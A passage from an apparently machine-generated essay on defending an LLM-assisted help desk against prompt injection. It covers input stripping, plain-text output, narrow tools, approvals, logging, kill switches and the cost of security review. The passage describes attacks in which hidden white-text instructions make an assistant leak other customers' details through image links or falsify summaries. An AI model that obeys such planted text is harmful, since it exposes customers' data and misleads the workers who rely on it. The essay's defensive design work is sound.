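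The assistant's job is to read strangers' messages, so the vendor cannot remove the second condition, exposure to untrusted content. The vendor can reduce the exposure by leaving out attachments and any text that the worker cannot see, such as white text on a white background. Workers then have to open attached invoices themselves. If they also want the assistant to look up a fault on the web, it should do so in a separate session without customer data, since *Agentic AI and Security* recommends splitting work so that no stage meets all three conditions.

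The program should display the model's summaries as plain text, without links or images. This closes the channel that attackers have used most often to exfiltrate data, and workers lose almost nothing. If a summary needs to refer to an earlier ticket, the model can give the ticket number, and the program can check the number and build the link itself.

The draft reply is harder to secure because it goes to whoever wrote the ticket, who may be the attacker. The vendor can't close this channel without giving up replies, so the third condition remains in part. Limiting access to one customer's records is the main protection. The program should also remove invisible characters from drafts and send replies only to the address on the customer's account.

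The assistant can look up the open customer and save a draft without approval. Sending a reply requires the worker to press a button, as it did in 2012. The assistant should have no tool for issuing refunds or changing a customer's email address, so workers continue to do both themselves. These limits narrow the third condition further and also prevent harm that involves no data theft. In return, the vendor gives up offering an assistant that can close tickets on its own, which some customers would pay for.

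**What the vendor logs.** OpenAI's guide recommends recording who started the task, which agent carried it out, what each tool did and where, who approved it and what changed. The vendor should also record the number of each ticket the model read, so that investigators can find a planted instruction. Logging doesn't remove any of the three conditions. Users lose some privacy, but the vendor can limit the loss by recording references to sensitive text instead of copying it.

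**How it is switched off.** Each customer's administrator needs one switch for the assistant and another for each tool, and the vendor needs a switch that turns the assistant off for all customers. According to OpenAI's guide, stopping an agent does not cancel credentials it has already passed to another service, so the vendor must be able to cancel those credentials too. Someone should also test that each switch disables everything it appears to, because Atlassian's web search setting did not. While the assistant is off, all three conditions are as they were in 2012, and workers have to read the tickets themselves.

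Suppose an attacker now sends this help desk the original complaint with a hidden request for other customers' details. The program removes the white text before the model sees it. If the attacker finds wording that gets through, the look-up function blocks access to the other accounts, and the browser shows any image address as text instead of loading the image. The attacker can still make the summary false, perhaps by adding a claim that a manager has promised a refund. A worker who trusts the summary might then pay the refund, so the vendor should show the customer's message beside the summary.

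### Where these designs reach their limits

People stop reading approval requests if they see too many. Suppose a worker handles 50 tickets a day and the assistant asks permission for four tool calls on each. At five seconds per request, approvals take about 17 minutes a day. If one ticket in 5,000 is hostile, the worker approves roughly 20,000 requests between hostile tickets and is unlikely to be paying attention when the next one arrives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers become a safety risk, and Meta lists blind confirmation among the ways its rule can fail. A vendor should save approval for the few actions that matter, and show the recipient and the exact change, not just the tool's name.

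Even careful approval comes too late to prevent some harm. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, much like the help desk's assistant. A person can reject a bad reply, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them another way.

Older products may also lack fine-grained permissions that the vendor could narrow for the assistant. The 2012 help desk might connect to its database through a single account that can read every customer's record, because its designers relied on the screens to limit what workers saw. The vendor would then have to add a check to every function the assistant can call. Adding checks to three functions is manageable, but adding them throughout an office suite is a large project.

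FIDES needs even more information, because somebody has to label the data. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to work out who could read it, though they acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. They marked a type of data as untrusted if an attack in the test used it. A vendor can't know in advance which types of data attackers will use, and labelling too much as untrusted would block useful work.

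Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general assistants cannot be secured with current models, but that assistants built for one application can be. They think an email assistant would lose little if its steps were fixed in advance, because it shouldn't take new instructions from incoming mail. Li and colleagues object that realistic work includes many legitimate instructions from outsiders. Both can be right about different products, since summarising a project's emails rarely requires new steps, while booking a trip through unfamiliar websites often does.

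### What a careful review would cost

Nobody appears to have published a figure for the time or money a vendor needs to review a language-model feature before adding it to an existing product. The guidance explains what to do but gives no such estimate, and the research on secure designs measures lost functionality rather than engineering hours. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES's extra model calls make it slower and more expensive to run, but they had not tried to make it efficient.

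Repair times, such as one week for ServiceNow or two months for the leading chatbot plugin, give only a rough idea of the work a flaw creates. They leave out the work of finding the flaw, and a repair can take longer once customers depend on the old behaviour.

The timing of a security review can affect its total cost more than the reviewers' salaries do. Suppose three people at $4,000 a week each spend six weeks on the help desk's permissions, output and tests, for a total of $72,000. If each week of delay costs the vendor $200,000, as in the earlier example, starting the review after the assistant is finished adds $1.2 million. If the reviewers start alongside the developers and only the last week of testing delays the launch, the delay costs $200,000. Judging by Harness's survey, most developers involve security staff later than that, so many companies are probably either paying for the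 longer delay or cutting the review short.

Kaya and colleagues found some chatbots that had stopped working because the supplier had withdrawn the model they used. Small developers who can't keep a chatbot running are unlikely to build a system like FIDES. They would benefit most if the companies that supply models and plugins made plain-text output, separate storage for conversations and narrow tools the default.

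A vendor can probably add a language model safely to a product like the help desk without giving up much. The assistant keeps the functions that save workers the most time, and most of the protection comes from ordinary code that a vendor could have written in 2023. A vendor that releases the unsafe version is therefore choosing to do so, even if competition rushed the release.

Microsoft could have stopped Copilot's pages from requesting pictures through Bing, and isolated its code interpreter properly, without users noticing much difference. Microsoft listed FIDES and the design patterns among its research in July 2025, yet ReLeak still worked a year later. But with today's technology, an assistant that reads everyone's email and freely decides what to do next cannot have the help desk's guarantees. Its vendor must either limit what the assistant does or accept that some attacks will succeed.
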